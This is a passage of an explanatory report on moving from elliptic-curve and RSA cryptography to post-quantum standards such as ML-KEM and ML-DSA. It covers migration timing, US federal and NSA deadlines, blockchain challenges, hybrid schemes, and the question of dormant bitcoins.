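The most reliable protection against a better attack is to replace the cryptography it targets. Post-quantum cryptography replaces elliptic-curve cryptography and RSA with schemes that Shor's algorithm can't break. NIST's main standards are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network, and ML-DSA, which is used for digital signatures. Both rely on lattices. A third standard, SLH-DSA, builds signatures from hash functions instead.

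The time available depends on what an organisation is protecting. Suppose that it needs M years to replace its encryption, that its messages must stay secret for S years after they are sent, and that an attacker will be able to break the old encryption in A years. Some messages are at risk if

M + S > A.

An organisation that finishes at the end of 2030 will take about four years from now. If its messages must stay secret for ten years, it needs the old encryption to hold until the end of 2040, because an attacker may already be storing copies. For most signatures S is close to zero, since a forgery is useful only while people still accept the old scheme. A device that can't change how it checks its software is an exception, because its owner needs the old signature to stay secure for as long as the device is in use.

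The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, sets an earlier deadline for key agreement than for signatures. Vought's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) gives federal agencies a five-phase plan: listing the cryptography they use by 2027, running trials by 2028, replacing key agreement in important systems by 2030 and signatures by 2031, and finishing the rest by 2035. Military and intelligence systems follow separate rules, described in ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* and the Department of War's *DoW PQC Strategy*.

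| US systems | Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New commercial national security systems | Support post-quantum cryptography | From the start of 2027 |
| Important federal systems | Use it for key agreement | End of 2030 |
| Important federal systems | Use it for signatures | End of 2031 |
| Federal contractors covered by a planned rule | Meet NIST's standards | End of 2030 |
| Department of War systems | Support it or be phased out | End of 2030 |
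| Department of War systems | Use it, with some exceptions | End of 2031 |
| Remaining federal systems | Complete the move | 2035 |

The contractor rule is at an early stage. The order gave officials 180 days, until 19 December 2026, to publish a proposal. Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* says the order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, but Vought's plan keeps 2035 for less important systems.

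On 2 December the NSA called on owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, it told them to list the cryptography they depend on, include post-quantum requirements in purchases and plan to replace hardware where necessary. It also prioritised the signatures that devices use to check their own software, because these may be impossible to change after purchase.

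The call followed the AI companies' private reports of weaknesses in existing cryptography. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, says in Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* that the company had been briefed and that it was "a big deal". OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had expected, with critical systems moved earlier. That is more than three years ahead of the federal deadline for key agreement, though two technology companies have a simpler job than a government with thousands of old systems.

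### What can still go wrong after the move

Post-quantum schemes already protect internet traffic, and Babbush and colleagues list several small blockchains that rely on them entirely. Larger blockchains are harder to change. An ECDSA signature is about 64 bytes, while SLH-DSA signatures are tens of kilobytes, according to Vought's memorandum. Every full copy of a blockchain must store the extra data, and earlier proposals to make Bitcoin handle more data ended in disputes and splits.

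Until a blockchain has moved to post-quantum cryptography, its users can reduce their exposure by not reusing addresses, since an attacker with a slow quantum computer needs a public key that stays visible for a long time. Hiding payments until the network records them would help against a faster quantum computer. Neither measure protects a key that is already public.

The replacement could also turn out to be weak. HAWK was still a candidate when Claude found the attack on it, and Anthropic recalls that SIKE, another post-quantum candidate, fell to an attack that took an hour on a laptop. One precaution is a hybrid, which combines an old scheme, such as elliptic-curve cryptography, with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. If, for illustration, the old scheme had a 10% chance of failing over some period, the new one had a 5% chance, and the failures were independent, the chance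 of both failing would be 0.5%. They may not be independent if the same AI systems are attacking both schemes. Once a large quantum computer exists, the elliptic-curve part would give no protection, so security would depend entirely on the new scheme.

Vought calls hybrids a complicated stopgap, and also asks agencies to build systems that let them change the cryptography without rewriting the software. That flexibility is useful whichever scheme fails next. The cryptographer Daniele Micciancio told Fortune that Anthropic's lattice result is no reason to stop migrating, since stopping would leave organisations on older methods such as RSA, which a much smaller quantum computer could break.

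Migration is the only safeguard here that would have made the contest's results harmless. Once people stop accepting elliptic-curve signatures, an attacker gains nothing from a circuit with fewer gates, and it no longer matters who has the verifier. Migration can't protect property that nobody can move to a new scheme, such as dormant bitcoins. Babbush and colleagues suggest that governments license and tax the recovery of these coins, under a legal framework like the one for sunken treasure. Bitcoin's users could also agree to make the coins permanently unspendable, which would leave attackers nothing to steal.
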